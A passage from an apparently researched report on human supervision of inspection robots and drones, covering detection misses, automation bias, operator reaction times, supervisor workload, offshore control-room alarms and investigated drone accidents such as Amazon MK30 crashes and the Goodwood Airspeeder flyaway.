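| 30 | Almost 100% | 75% | 50% |

The Purdue test gives good evidence that misses share causes. All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks, one of them 83 mm long. If each inspector had independently had a 50% chance of finding that crack, the chance of all 30 missing it would have been about one in a billion. Something about the crack, such as its position at the edge of a weld, must have made it hard to see. Yet 23 of the 30 found the shortest crack, which was 13 mm long and ran from a rivet hole.

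A robot on daily rounds usually takes its pictures from the same places and angles, and the same program reads them. Repeating the rounds helps find defects missed because of conditions that change from day to day, such as glare, rain or a passing shadow, but it does not help find a crack on the far side of a beam or one that the program consistently takes for a scratch. To find those cracks, the owner has to change the inspection. The robot could photograph the beam from the other side, light it from a low angle or carry a different sensor, or a second program could read the pictures. Lighting alone may matter a lot, since inspectors made 20 of their 21 correct finds on the weathering steel with a flashlight.

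Daily rounds give more chances to see a growing crack, but the Memphis cracks did not grow gradually. A robot with a clear view of the outside of the girder might have found the fracture within days, rather than years, of it breaking through, but its photographs would have given no warning before then. An earlier warning would have required a better ultrasonic test than the one in 1982.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated passes. If the software wrongly flags a sound spot on 5% of passes, independently each time, it will flag 19% of sound spots at least once in four passes, and 79% at least once in 30. The owner could ignore a spot until the software has flagged it twice in four passes. This would cut false alarms to about 1.4% of sound spots, but would also cut detection of defects from 94% to 69%, even in the favourable case where misses are independent.

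### People checking the software

A human second reader helps most when the person and the software miss cracks for different reasons. If each independently finds half the cracks, together they find 75%. But if the person opens only the photographs the software flagged, the pair can't find anything the software missed. If the person then confirms 90% of the flagged cracks, the share of all cracks found falls from 50% to 45%. Checking alerts is worthwhile because it removes false alarms, but an owner shouldn't count it as a second inspection.

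A person who looks at every photograph may still not judge it independently after seeing the software's answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated results and discount evidence against them. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people missed problems that an automated system had failed to flag, and they also followed its wrong advice. Similar evidence exists for AI-assisted medical diagnosis. The size of the effect varies with the task, the display's design and how accountable people are for the result.

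*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports a related problem from an experiment in which novice inspectors looked for "smells", or signs of poor quality, in written software requirements. With ChatGPT's help, they detected the smells less accurately and saved no significant time. Their accuracy in classifying the smells did not change significantly. Those who began with ChatGPT also learned less from the exercise.

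Reading text is quite different from looking for cracks, and experienced engineers may resist bad suggestions better than novices. Still, the help made detection worse, and detection is the part of the task that owners most want software to improve. The effect on learning is also a concern for bridge inspection because so many inspectors have seen few real cracks. If trainees start by checking a program's alerts, they may never learn to find the defects it misses.

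People over-trust software in several fields, and inspectors of bridges and turbines probably do too, but some people do so more than others. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people evaluating AI suggestions, found that their attitudes toward AI predicted their success better than demographic factors did. An owner therefore can't assume that any qualified engineer will be good at checking the software's results.

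A simple precaution is to have the person read the photographs before seeing the software's marks, then compare the two sets of findings. This saves no labour, so owners might reserve it for parts whose failure could bring down the structure. For everything else, the software could read the photographs first, and a person could then check its alerts and a sample of the photographs it passed as clean.

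Such a sample is weak protection when cracks are rare. In the earlier example, the software missed two cracks among 9,483 unflagged photographs. A person who examined 300 of these at random would have only about a 6% chance of seeing either one, so finding none would be little evidence of how many the software misses. A more informative test is to mix in photographs of known cracks that were not used to train the software, without telling the reviewer, and count how many the reviewer and the software each find.

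Campbell and colleagues recommend a practical exam of this kind for human inspectors, because training and experience predicted performance so poorly. One version would require inspectors to find 50% of cracks shorter than 25 mm, 65% of those from 25 to 75 mm, and 80% of longer ones. Another would also count false alarms. Connor, who worked on the Purdue trials, has since described performance tests for inspection drones and urges owners not to use untested technology on their structures. Owners could also use the inspectors' exam to test defect-recognition software on drone images of the same specimens. The results would show them which cracks the software misses and whether a human reader tends to miss the same ones.

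## Can a distant supervisor notice trouble and step in?

A distant supervisor can usually deal with a fault that takes minutes to cause harm, as long as an alarm alerts them. Supervisors are bad at spotting rare trouble by watching a screen, and they are far too slow to stop a drone that is about to hit a wall. Companies that run inspection robots seem to have published almost nothing on how quickly their supervisors react, so most of the evidence comes from other industries, short experiments and interviews.

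### Why people lose track of a machine that works well

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of this problem and deals mainly with process plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. The operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are poor at this kind of watching, and that they get worse at taking over the less often they do it.

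Experiments going back to 1950 have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators therefore need an audible alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. A traditional way to keep operators alert is to make them log the readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

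Manual skill also fades without practice, especially the ability to judge the timing and size of corrections. An operator who once ran a plant by hand, but has since only monitored it, may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. A drone pilot who has spent months watching automatic flights would probably have the same difficulty taking over beside a turbine blade.

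Operators also need time to understand what is going on. In manually controlled plants, they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act immediately must rely on much less information.

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, studied this last problem under the name of situation awareness, which means noticing what is around you, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made the program fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Their awareness was probably low because they had been receiving information passively instead of working with it. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

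Later research supports this. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues reviewed many such experiments. According to National Academies slides on their review, people look less at a process as automation takes over more of it, and then fail to notice when the automation goes wrong.

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley calls the result the automation conundrum: the more reliable an autonomous system becomes, the less its operators know about what it is doing, and the less likely they are to take over successfully. The problem applies to robots like the one on the Shell platform. That robot needed help only once every few days, so its supervisor had little practice at stepping in and little reason to keep watching.

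Automation can also hide a developing fault. If one of a drone's motors weakens, the flight controller drives the other motors harder, so the drone looks steady until the controller has no power in reserve. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual corrections of this kind and fail obviously instead of gradually. For a drone, this could mean an alarm that sounds when holding position takes unusual power, well before the drone starts to drift.

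To counter the loss of skill, she suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practice on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get little practice at work. This may be unwelcome to an owner who buys a reliable robot to save on staff, but pilots could easily fly part of a routine mission by hand in open water or clear air.

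Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies of training, procedures, better design and more automation. In their sense, an irony is a solution that makes the problem bigger. Alarms, for example, make up for poor attention until there are too many for anyone to attend to them all.

Newer AI does not seem to remove these difficulties. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) finds that Bainbridge's warnings still apply and adds new ones, including that AI systems are hard to understand and their limits are hard to see. A supervisor who can't tell which conditions cause errors in a robot's vision software won't know when to pay closer attention.

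### Seconds to a collision, minutes to a fault

A drone 3 metres from a wall and closing at 2 metres per second will hit it in 1.5 seconds. If the video takes a quarter of a second to reach the supervisor and the stop command takes as long to return, the link adds half a second of delay. An attentive person might need another 1.5 seconds to see the danger, understand it and press the button, so the command would arrive half a second after the collision. Even with no link delay, it would arrive just as the drone hit the wall.

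The drone also needs room to brake. Its total stopping distance is

*d* = *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*²/2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t*₁ the link delay, *t*₂ the reaction time and *a* the rate at which it slows down. With braking at 4 m/s², the supervisor would need 4.5 metres to stop the drone, 4 of which it would cover before starting to brake. An onboard system that reacted in a tenth of a second would need only 0.7 metres. For the supervisor to be able to stop it within 3 metres, the drone would have to fly at less than about 1.4 m/s.

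These figures assume that the supervisor is already looking at the right screen. Someone who is talking to a colleague or checking another robot will take longer. Bainbridge argued that when failures develop within seconds, the automatic response must be reliable, whatever it costs, and that if this is impossible and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Obstacle avoidance falls under that rule, but a person can still reduce the risk beforehand by setting a lower speed or a greater distance from the wall.

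Slow faults, by contrast, can leave a supervisor time to step in. An underwater vehicle whose position estimate drifts by 100 metres an hour is less than 2 metres off after one minute and about 8 metres off after five. In open water, a supervisor who gets an alarm has plenty of time to tell the vehicle to stop or surface. Near a pipe, an 8-metre error could be far too large. The supervisor also needs an independent sign that the estimate is wrong, such as an acoustic position fix, because a map that shows only the vehicle's own estimate will look normal.

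Several minutes may be too short to find the cause of a fault. If operators need a quarter of an hour to understand the state of a plant, a supervisor with five minutes should probably halt the robot first and diagnose the fault afterwards. Bainbridge suggested gaining time with responses that operators have practised until they are automatic. For a robot, a single, well-rehearsed "hold position" command would be a sensible response.

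### What recent experiments have tested

Recent experiments mostly test what people do once they know there is a problem. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. When a critical situation arose, a sound signaled that they were now in charge. The video stopped ten seconds later, and participants then had seven seconds to choose one of up to six possible actions or reject them all.

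They therefore had up to 17 seconds from the sound to the deadline, during which a drone flying at 2 m/s would travel 34 metres. The video also paused while they chose, which a real drone wouldn't do unless it could hover safely. The pause was reasonable because the experiment was about how people judge their moral responsibility when software supports their decisions. But a design that gives a supervisor this much time would work only for fairly slow faults, or for a drone that first stops by itself.

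Research on cars uses similar intervals. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) describes a test in which drivers did another task while a semi-autonomous car drove. A sound and a visual message warned them 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the car stopped driving itself, and a countdown showed the time left. They took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel. The analysis covered 37 people. The experimenters chose the intervals, so they do not measure how fast people can react. Pressing the button shows that a driver has accepted control, but not that they understand the traffic.

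A supervisor who gets no alarm has to decide when to intervene as well as how. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared novice, intermediate and experienced supervisors of a simulated robot in a tunnel. The robot failed at a set point in each of four scenarios, and the researchers measured how long before or after that point the supervisors stepped in.

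Novices stepped in at significantly different times from the other two groups. They waited for obvious signs, such as the robot stalling, getting close to an obstacle or returning to a place it had already visited. People who knew the robot's behaviour gave it more time to solve the problem itself. The scenario affected timing more than expertise did, so a supervisor who responds well to one kind of failure may respond badly to another.

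It is sensible for a supervisor to wait if the robot can recover on its own, since this avoids needless interruptions. But waiting could cause a collision when the robot is beside a turbine blade. Operators therefore can't judge a supervisor only by how quickly they step in, and need to agree beforehand which situations call for an immediate stop.

*FleetScape* (2026) comes closest to inspection work. Drone pilots supervised a simulated fleet inspecting a building. Their mixed-reality display showed the fleet as a miniature scene. They had seven minutes to visit as many inspection points as possible, which meant launching charged drones, changing routes and sometimes flying by hand. The researchers paused the task at intervals and asked the pilots what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. This is a good test of situation awareness, because a pilot who has lost track of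 half the drones can still avoid a crash by luck.

Sometimes someone other than the supervisor is best placed to help. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), 20 people worked in pairs with a nursing robot, one beside it and one at a remote screen. When the robot failed, for instance because it needed to replace an expired item, software chose which of the two should pause work and help. The pairs finished their tasks significantly faster with this method. An unstaffed platform has nobody on site to help, but a control room could still send a navigation fault to a pilot and an unusual reading to an inspection engineer.

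The drone tasks in these experiments lasted 40 seconds and seven minutes, far less than the half hour after which attention fails, and they kept participants busy. They therefore provide little evidence about how well someone supervises a robot after watching it work faultlessly for hours. A more useful test would run for a full shift, include one or two unannounced faults, and measure how long the supervisor took to notice each fault and make the robot safe.

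### How many robots can one person watch?

Robots save more labour if one person can supervise several of them. *Attune* (2026) distinguishes between operators watching the camera feeds continuously and operators responding to alerts from robots that need help. Continuous watching quickly becomes unrealistic as the number of robots grows, so most calculations assume alerts.

A common rule of thumb uses two averages. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person then spends on it. The number of robots that one person can handle, called the fan-out, is

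fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If each robot works for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or the number of robots one supervisor can handle, is 20/4 + 1 = 6. The supervisor can help one robot while the other five work, provided the robots need help one at a time and at even intervals.

Real robots won't need help on such a schedule. Each needs attention for 4 minutes out of every 24, or one-sixth of the time. If the robots need help independently of one another, the chance that none of the six needs it at a given moment is (5/6)⁶, or 33%. The chance that exactly one does is 40%, and the chance that two or more do is 26%.

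This figure is still optimistic because it holds only if every robot gets help immediately. With only one supervisor, a second robot that needs help has to wait while the first is being helped, and a third may join it. The table compares both cases using the same averages of 20 and 4 minutes. The last two columns use a standard queueing calculation in which the times vary randomly around those averages.

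| Robots | Two or more need help, if each gets it immediately | Two or more need help, with one supervisor | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 5% | 40 seconds |
| 3 | 7% | 15% | 1.5 minutes |
| 4 | 13% | 28% | 2.6 minutes |
| 6 | 26% | 58% | 5.7 minutes |

With six robots, only about four are working at any moment, so an owner who bought six because of the formula would get less work from them than expected. Three or four robots seem more realistic for these averages. A robot that can wait safely loses only time, but if it can't, even the 5% for two robots may be too high.

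Interaction time should also include the time the supervisor needs to understand the situation. If the supervisor spends two minutes working out where the robot is and what it was doing, then four minutes helping it, the fan-out (the number of robots one person can supervise) falls from six to about four. So a good display could save more labour than a slightly more capable robot.

Few measured ratios of robots to supervisors are available. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed robots that were learning four manipulation tasks in a laboratory and used the results to estimate the workload of one person overseeing ten robots. The fan-out column below applies the rule of thumb to the same times, treating running time as neglect time.

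| Task | Running time | Human help | Fan-out | Share of one person's time for ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 s | 21 s | 118 | 8.5% |
| Mouse | 1,909 s | 45 s | 43 | 23.6% |
| Brush | 1,030 s | 23 s | 45 | 22.3% |
| Test tube | 1,365 s | 42 s | 33 | 30.8% |

These ratios are much better than 20 to 4. Even for the test-tube task, two or more of ten robots would need help at once less than 4% of the time if each robot needed help independently of the others. But the researchers timed only one robot at a time, and they warn that the averages don't establish a maximum for simultaneous alerts or waiting times. A laboratory robot can also stop and wait for help, which a drone in a gust can't always do.

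Offshore robots probably don't run into trouble independently of one another. A squall can disrupt every drone at a wind farm in the same minute, and a failed satellite link can cut off every vehicle that depends on it. The supervisor would then get all their requests for help at once, when remote help is hardest to give. Operators can reduce the problem by staggering launches and making sure each robot can stop safely without help. They should base the number of robots on the worst plausible hour, not the average one.

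The formula gives unrealistically high numbers for very reliable robots. If a robot needs five minutes of help a week, the fan-out is about 2,000, but no supervisor would know what 2,000 robots were doing. The practical limits are the supervisor's attention and the number of robots that a single event can disable. The law may also limit how many drones one person can supervise.

### What changes when ROV pilots move ashore

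SINTEF's study for the Norwegian regulator also examined how the work changes when pilots control ROVs from shore. For *Undersøkelser av fordeler og ulemper ved landstyrt ROV-inspeksjoner og -operasjoner på undervannsanlegg*, Thieme, Grøtli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 people from nine companies, including Equinor, Aker BP, Saipem and Oceaneering. ROVs launched from crewed ships still do an estimated 90 to 99% of underwater inspection and repair off Norway, but pilots now commonly steer them from shore.

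A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) usually has a crew of several people. One pilot steers the vehicle and keeps its cable from snagging, while a second controls its arms. An inspector tells the pilots where to look, and a supervisor coordinates the teams when two ROVs work together. On a ship, the crew normally shares a control room, so the inspector can point at the screen and ask for another view.

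Inspectors have more trouble asking a pilot for a closer look when the two work in different places. Thieme and colleagues heard of inspectors on shore whose video was so poor that they had to analyse the recordings after the inspection, when it was too late to ask. They had to rely on the pilots to notice anything suspicious and slow down or move closer. A poor connection to the inspector could therefore lower the quality of what the robot recorded.

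Interviewees considered variation in the communication delay decisive for precise steering, presumably because a pilot can learn to allow for a steady half-second delay but not for a delay that keeps changing. When the link is poor, some companies can switch off less important data to protect video and voice. If the link fails completely, the remotely operated vehicle can hold its position or return to its garage, but a ship may have to recover it if contact doesn't come back.

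On shore, the room doesn't move, people sleep better, and a replacement can come in when someone falls ill. Offshore crews typically work 12-hour shifts for two weeks, while crews on land work eight-hour shifts. Rested people probably watch better. Interviewees said that inspectors who spend days in front of a screen struggle to catch every detail, especially along pipelines.

Shorter shifts also mean three handovers a day instead of two, with more chances for misunderstandings to spread. A crew on shore can inspect one site in the morning and another in the afternoon, and Thieme and colleagues warn that people may confuse the two, particularly if the drawings of an older site are inaccurate. In the worst case, poor communication between shore and platform could lead someone to open the wrong valve.

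Some interviewees thought automation would make inspections more consistent, since pilots fly less consistently when they are tired. Others objected that a fully automatic survey might bring back poor data, or that staff might find a leak only after the vehicle had left. Both could be right, because automation suits a long pipeline survey but helps much less if nobody looks at the data until a return trip has become expensive.

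Companies told SINTEF that work is organised in largely the same way when people move ashore. SINTEF was less sure, and recommended that companies test their working procedures as well as the technology. That seems right, because many of the problems involve handovers and conversations. But the study collected opinions rather than measuring reaction times or missed defects. Few of the interviewees were ROV pilots, who would know most about what changes at the controls, so SINTEF recommended a separate study of their experience.

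### Handing over through a temporary safe state

An autonomous system that meets a problem it can't solve may stop or hand full control to a person who hasn't been following its work. Rodica Mihai, a researcher at the Norwegian institute NORCE, and her co-authors propose a step in between. Their 2026 paper on human oversight of AI-based automation concerns oil and gas drilling, where abrupt control changes can be dangerous and sensors cannot measure everything directly.

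Havtil, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, describes the paper's three "what if" scenarios. In the first, an autonomous drilling system makes decisions from uncertain data, and the drillers don't know enough about what it is doing to intervene in time. In the second, an operator supervises an AI system that controls pressure in the well, but loses track of the situation because the display doesn't show clearly enough what the system bases its decisions on. In the third, a planning tool built on a language model produces a faulty plan, and people who don't understand the tool's limits misuse it.

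Inspection robots could fail in similar ways. An underwater vehicle might follow a bad position estimate while its display shows a precise-looking line on a map, or a language-model planner might send a walking robot to the wrong pump. The supervisor needs to see both the estimated position and how uncertain it is. Mihai and her co-authors also warn against showing too much, and recommend different information for different roles. An operator needs to know about the system's uncertainty and next actions, while someone in a more supervisory role needs to understand its limitations.

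The method for handing over control is called Safe Mode Management. When something unexpected happens, the system enters a temporary safe state and stays there while the operator works out what is going on. The operator takes manual control only after that. This addresses Bainbridge's observation that people need time to understand the situation before they can control a process well.

For a robot, the steps might look like this:

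1. The robot detects that its position estimate has become unreliable.
2. It moves away from the structure if it can do so safely, then holds still.
3. It sends an alarm with its last reliable position, its battery level and the reason it stopped.
4. The supervisor reviews the situation and decides whether to resume, steer by hand or call the robot back.

The method gives a distant supervisor more time to respond to some emergencies. It works only if the robot recognises that something is wrong, and the safe state has to last long enough for the supervisor to step in. A robot standing on a platform deck can wait for hours. A hovering drone with ten minutes of battery left, four of which it needs for the flight home, can wait only six minutes before it has to return or land by itself.

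The three scenarios are thought experiments, so they show how oversight could fail but not how often it does. Tests with drillers or robot supervisors would have to show whether people make better decisions after a pause in a safe state.

### The alarms at Valemon

A handover also fails if the supervisor misses the alarm. In March 2026 Norwegian inspectors visited the control room in Bergen from which Equinor runs Valemon, a North Sea gas platform that normally has nobody aboard. Their audit shows in detail how remote supervision works in practice at a large, experienced company, though it did not cover robots.

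The operators in that room also monitor Hywind Tampen, a group of 11 floating wind turbines that supply power to other platforms. They work with two completely different systems, each with its own screens and alarms. Havtil's *Tilsyn med Valemon* (2026) concluded that Equinor had not made sure that operators could notice and deal with alarms quickly enough for safe operation.

More alarms stayed active on the platform's system than Equinor's own rules allowed. Equinor had given itself an exemption in 2023 and extended it several times without adding new measures. Alarm messages mixed Norwegian and English, though they were all supposed to be in Norwegian, and the company had known about this since 2016. Operators also found some of the wind turbine messages unclear.

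Equinor did not know how many alarms its operators had to handle in total because nobody had added the wind turbine alarms to those from the platform. A different part of the company managed the turbine alarm system without involving the operators. Each system could have met its own alarm limit while the two together overloaded the operators.

The screens were also out of date. They still showed connections to Heimdal, a platform that had been removed from the sea, and overrides of safety functions connected with Heimdal had stayed active since 2023. Staff shortages had prevented some necessary changes to the control system, so operators had to work around parts of it. An operator used to ignoring wrong information on a screen could easily ignore a correct warning beside it.

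Havtil found five breaches of the regulations in all, and Offshore reported that Equinor had until 19 June to explain how it would address them. The audit report is evidence of weak conditions for oversight, not of a particular failure to intervene. It does not describe an accident caused by the alarms, and the inspectors did not measure how quickly operators responded.

Other fields have had alarm problems like Valemon's. In *Equinor Johan Sverdrup control room*, Havtil orders Equinor to reduce the rate of new alarms there, in both normal and critical situations, after earlier audits found problems that Equinor did not correct. Havtil's *Equinor Martin Linge process safety and technical safety* describes too many alarms in critical situations at a third field, and an exemption that Equinor had extended five times.

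Robots could easily make alarms harder to follow in such a control room. If Equinor added a walking robot and a drone at Valemon, each with its maker's own software, the operators might have four alarm systems to follow. Before adding a robot, an owner should count the alarms that the operator monitoring it would already receive, in both busy and quiet hours, and then test whether that operator notices the robot's alarm among the others.

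## What do accidents show about automation and human control?

Investigated accidents include failures of both automation and human control. Automation has flown drones into obstacles and shut off their propellers in mid-air, while people have misjudged heights and restarted a drone that had stopped safely. In several cases, the person responsible for the machine lacked either the information or the working controls to prevent the crash.

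The best-documented accidents involve delivery drones and a racing drone. Delivery drones cross whole neighbourhoods at high speed, while an inspection drone moves slowly around one structure, so delivery drones' accident rates are a poor guide to the risks of inspection. The ways these drones failed are more relevant, because inspection drones also rely on sensors, radio links and checks that people made earlier in the day.

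### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, set out the facts in two reports without giving a probable cause. The times come from copies of those reports, NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) for the first drone and NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) for the second.

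| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47 | The first drone leaves, on a route about 61 metres high |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits the crane, and the crane operator stops work |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

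The crashes injured nobody, but they wrecked both drones and started a battery fire. The air was calm and clear. Amazon's crews scanned the area only twice a day, so the next scan was not due until about midday. The MK30 also carries equipment to detect and avoid obstacles, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026), but this equipment did not prevent either collision.

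A person had a much better chance of preventing the second crash than the first. The first drone's data stopped more than seven minutes before the second drone left, which was plenty of time to hold the launch. The crane operator knew what had happened, but Amazon's staff may have known only that a drone had stopped transmitting. The NTSB's account doesn't describe what the staff saw or whether anyone considered holding the second flight.

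After an internal review, Amazon said it was confident "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them", according to AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. It promised to look out for moving obstacles and resumed flights two days after the crashes, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, an American pilots' group, saw signs of a "systemic problem", according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The pilots' group has the better argument because, even if both drones worked as designed, Amazon's operation relied on a three-hour-old check and launched a second drone along the same route after losing the first.

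A similar accident happened at an energy site in July 2017. According to the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, a drone was following programmed waypoints to survey the shore at Hinkley Point, beside a construction site. The wind changed and widened the drone's turns, so it overshot its waypoints and flew over the site. During one overshoot it began to descend, as programmed, and hit a crane about 250 metres inland. Someone watching its track could have noticed the danger, because the drone had strayed more than once. In Arizona, by contrast, the first drone was on its planned route, so a map of its position would have looked normal until the collision.

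Cranes, scaffolding and maintenance vessels also come and go at bridges and wind farms, so a person's check before a flight helps only if it is recent.

### Failures of the automation itself

The MK30 had already crashed in testing. In December 2024, one drone cut power to its propellers 66 metres above an airfield in Oregon, and four minutes later a second did the same at 56 metres, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Both drones had wrongly detected a landing. The NTSB gave the accident's probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

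The weather's role is less clear. Claims Journal and DroneDJ (2025) cite a Bloomberg report that the update made the drones' laser sensors more easily confused by rain, but FLYING notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Claims Journal adds that the MK30 lacked a backup landing sensor that the previous model had.

A drone falling from 66 metres reaches the ground in less than four seconds, so a supervisor could hardly have diagnosed the fault and restarted the motors. The best thing a person could have done was to stop the rest of the fleet in the four minutes between the crashes because, as in Arizona, the second drone had the same weakness as the first.

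The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 test in which Amazon staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above a hovering MK30 drone. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned takeoff, began to oscillate and crashed. An inspection drone between a turbine blade and its tower could easily hit one obstacle while avoiding another in the same way.

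The NTSB attributed this crash to the unmanned aircraft system's failure to keep clear of an obstacle. Its findings also include "Aircraft control - Pilot", although the narrative describes no mistake by the pilot. Anyone compiling statistics from those findings could count the accident as human error.

Automatic responses can also limit the damage from a collision, but they may fail after a similar one. In November 2025 an Amazon MK30 delivery drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, while climbing away from a delivery. It then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which the drone looks for a clear spot and sets itself down. FLYING reports some propeller damage and no injuries. A year later another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable near Detroit after a delivery, lost a propeller and ended up on a garage, tangled in power lines. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage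 after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, opened an investigation.

An automatic landing can also be dangerous if the drone is not over clear ground. The AAIB investigated a British police drone that strong wind carried out of its pilot's sight over the town of Poole. The link failed, and when the battery ran low, the drone landed automatically and hit a house. One of its two batteries had disconnected soon after take-off, which limited its speed, but the user manual did not mention this restriction, according to the *AAIB-27040 accident report extract* from CHIRP, a British programme for confidential safety reports.

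### The kill switch at Goodwood

A 2019 accident in England shows how little an attentive person can do without a working control. The Alauda Airspeeder was a 95 kg electric drone, a scale model of a planned racing aircraft. On 4 July it flew a demonstration at Goodwood Aerodrome in front of about 200 guests. The drone had no flight recorder, so the AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) reconstructs the accident mostly from video.

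About 65 seconds after take-off, the drone levelled off without a command. The pilot immediately realised he had lost control and told the colleague beside him, whose job was to operate the emergency cut-off, or kill switch. The colleague tried it, but it had no effect. The drone climbed for about four minutes to roughly 2,400 metres, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then its battery ran down and it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, without hurting anyone.

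The software was designed to level the drone and freeze the throttle at its last setting if the drone lost its radio link, and it did so. The drone had been starting a climbing turn, so levelling it at that throttle made it climb. It had no satellite positioning and couldn't return home by itself.

The kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency, so on paper it was independent of the main controls. In practice it had several weaknesses:

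- It communicated in one direction only, so the team could not tell that it had lost contact until they tried to use it.
- The team had tested the range of the main control link but not that of the kill switch.
- If the switch itself lost power, the drone kept flying.
- The operator's safety case, its written argument that the flight would be safe, said every spotter would have a kill switch. Only one was available that day.

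Investigators found two parts detached from the switch's circuit board. When they reattached the parts, the switch worked every time. They could not establish why the pilot had lost control, according to *UAV, vicinity Goodwood West Sussex UK, 2019*.

Even a working switch would have carried a risk, because at the display's highest speed and permitted height, the drone would have travelled another 50 metres after losing power.

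The Airspeeder drone is a poor guide to how often commercial inspection drones fail, because Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that its makers had not designed, built or tested it to any recognisable standard. The AAIB also found that several statements in the drone's safety case were untrue. The Civil Aviation Authority had relied on that safety case to allow the flight and had not inspected the drone. The owner of an inspection robot could make the same mistake by relying on a supervisor's stop button without testing it at the distances and in the surroundings where the robot will work.

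### Collisions at wind farms

In July 2023, a DJI Matrice 300 survey drone was on the third day of a series of automated mapping missions in Northumberland. According to the AAIB, it lost the correction signal that makes its satellite positioning precise, and it paused while turning away from a wind turbine. It had stopped safely, but when the pilot resumed the flight, it first went back along its earlier path. It hit the turbine, as Aviation Safety Network's *Incident DJI Matrice 300 unregistered, Thursday 20 July 2023* records.

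In a comment on what appears to be the same accident, CHIRP explains that the drone reversed to return to the point where it had lost the signal, so as to leave no gap in its data. Meanwhile the wind had shifted and the turbine had turned with it, which put a blade in the drone's path. CHIRP could not tell whether the drone's vision sensors were switched on, or whether the blade was moving too fast for them.

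The drone waited for the pilot's command before it moved, but this did not prevent the accident, because the pilot apparently did not expect the drone to reverse or the blade to be there. A pause before a handover, as in the Norwegian drilling proposal, is therefore not enough. The supervisor also has to know what the robot will do next and whether its surroundings have changed.

Pilots also crash drones into turbines through simpler mistakes. In March 2020, a drone surveying a sewage works near Bristol hit a turbine because its pilot had misjudged the turbine's height (AAIB, 2020). Obstacle avoidance might well have prevented the crash.

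Having several people present doesn't guarantee that one of them is watching. *Risk of collision with offshore installations from attendant vessels*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), describes a crewed wind farm vessel in dynamic positioning mode, in which a computer controls the thrusters. One officer changed the heading, which put the vessel on course for a turbine, while a second was busy with something unrelated to navigation. The master, who had come to the bridge for another reason, noticed and took control, but too late to avoid the collision. Drivers can become similarly inattentive. The NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed to two fatal crashes of Ford cars.

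Uncrewed vessels also depend on other people seeing them. Riviera reports that Britain's marine accident investigators opened an inquiry into a collision between the uncrewed survey vessel X-18 and a crew transfer vessel, Iceni Legend, at the Greater Gabbard wind farm on 19 September 2025. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes what may be the same accident. In that account, the crewed vessel was heading into bright reflected sunlight, and its crew did not see the low craft, which sank immediately after the collision. The human lookout failed, but both vessels have a duty to avoid a collision, so it would be premature to blame the crew alone.

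These accidents involve aircraft and surface vessels, so they offer little evidence about walking robots, which can usually stop without falling, or about underwater vehicles with weak communication links.

### What companies do not record

Accident reports mostly leave out the occasions when someone prevented an accident. *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (Ottermo, Wille and colleagues, 2021), a SINTEF study for Havtil, examined how companies record such events in automated drilling. It drew on a document review, interviews with people in the industry and workshops.

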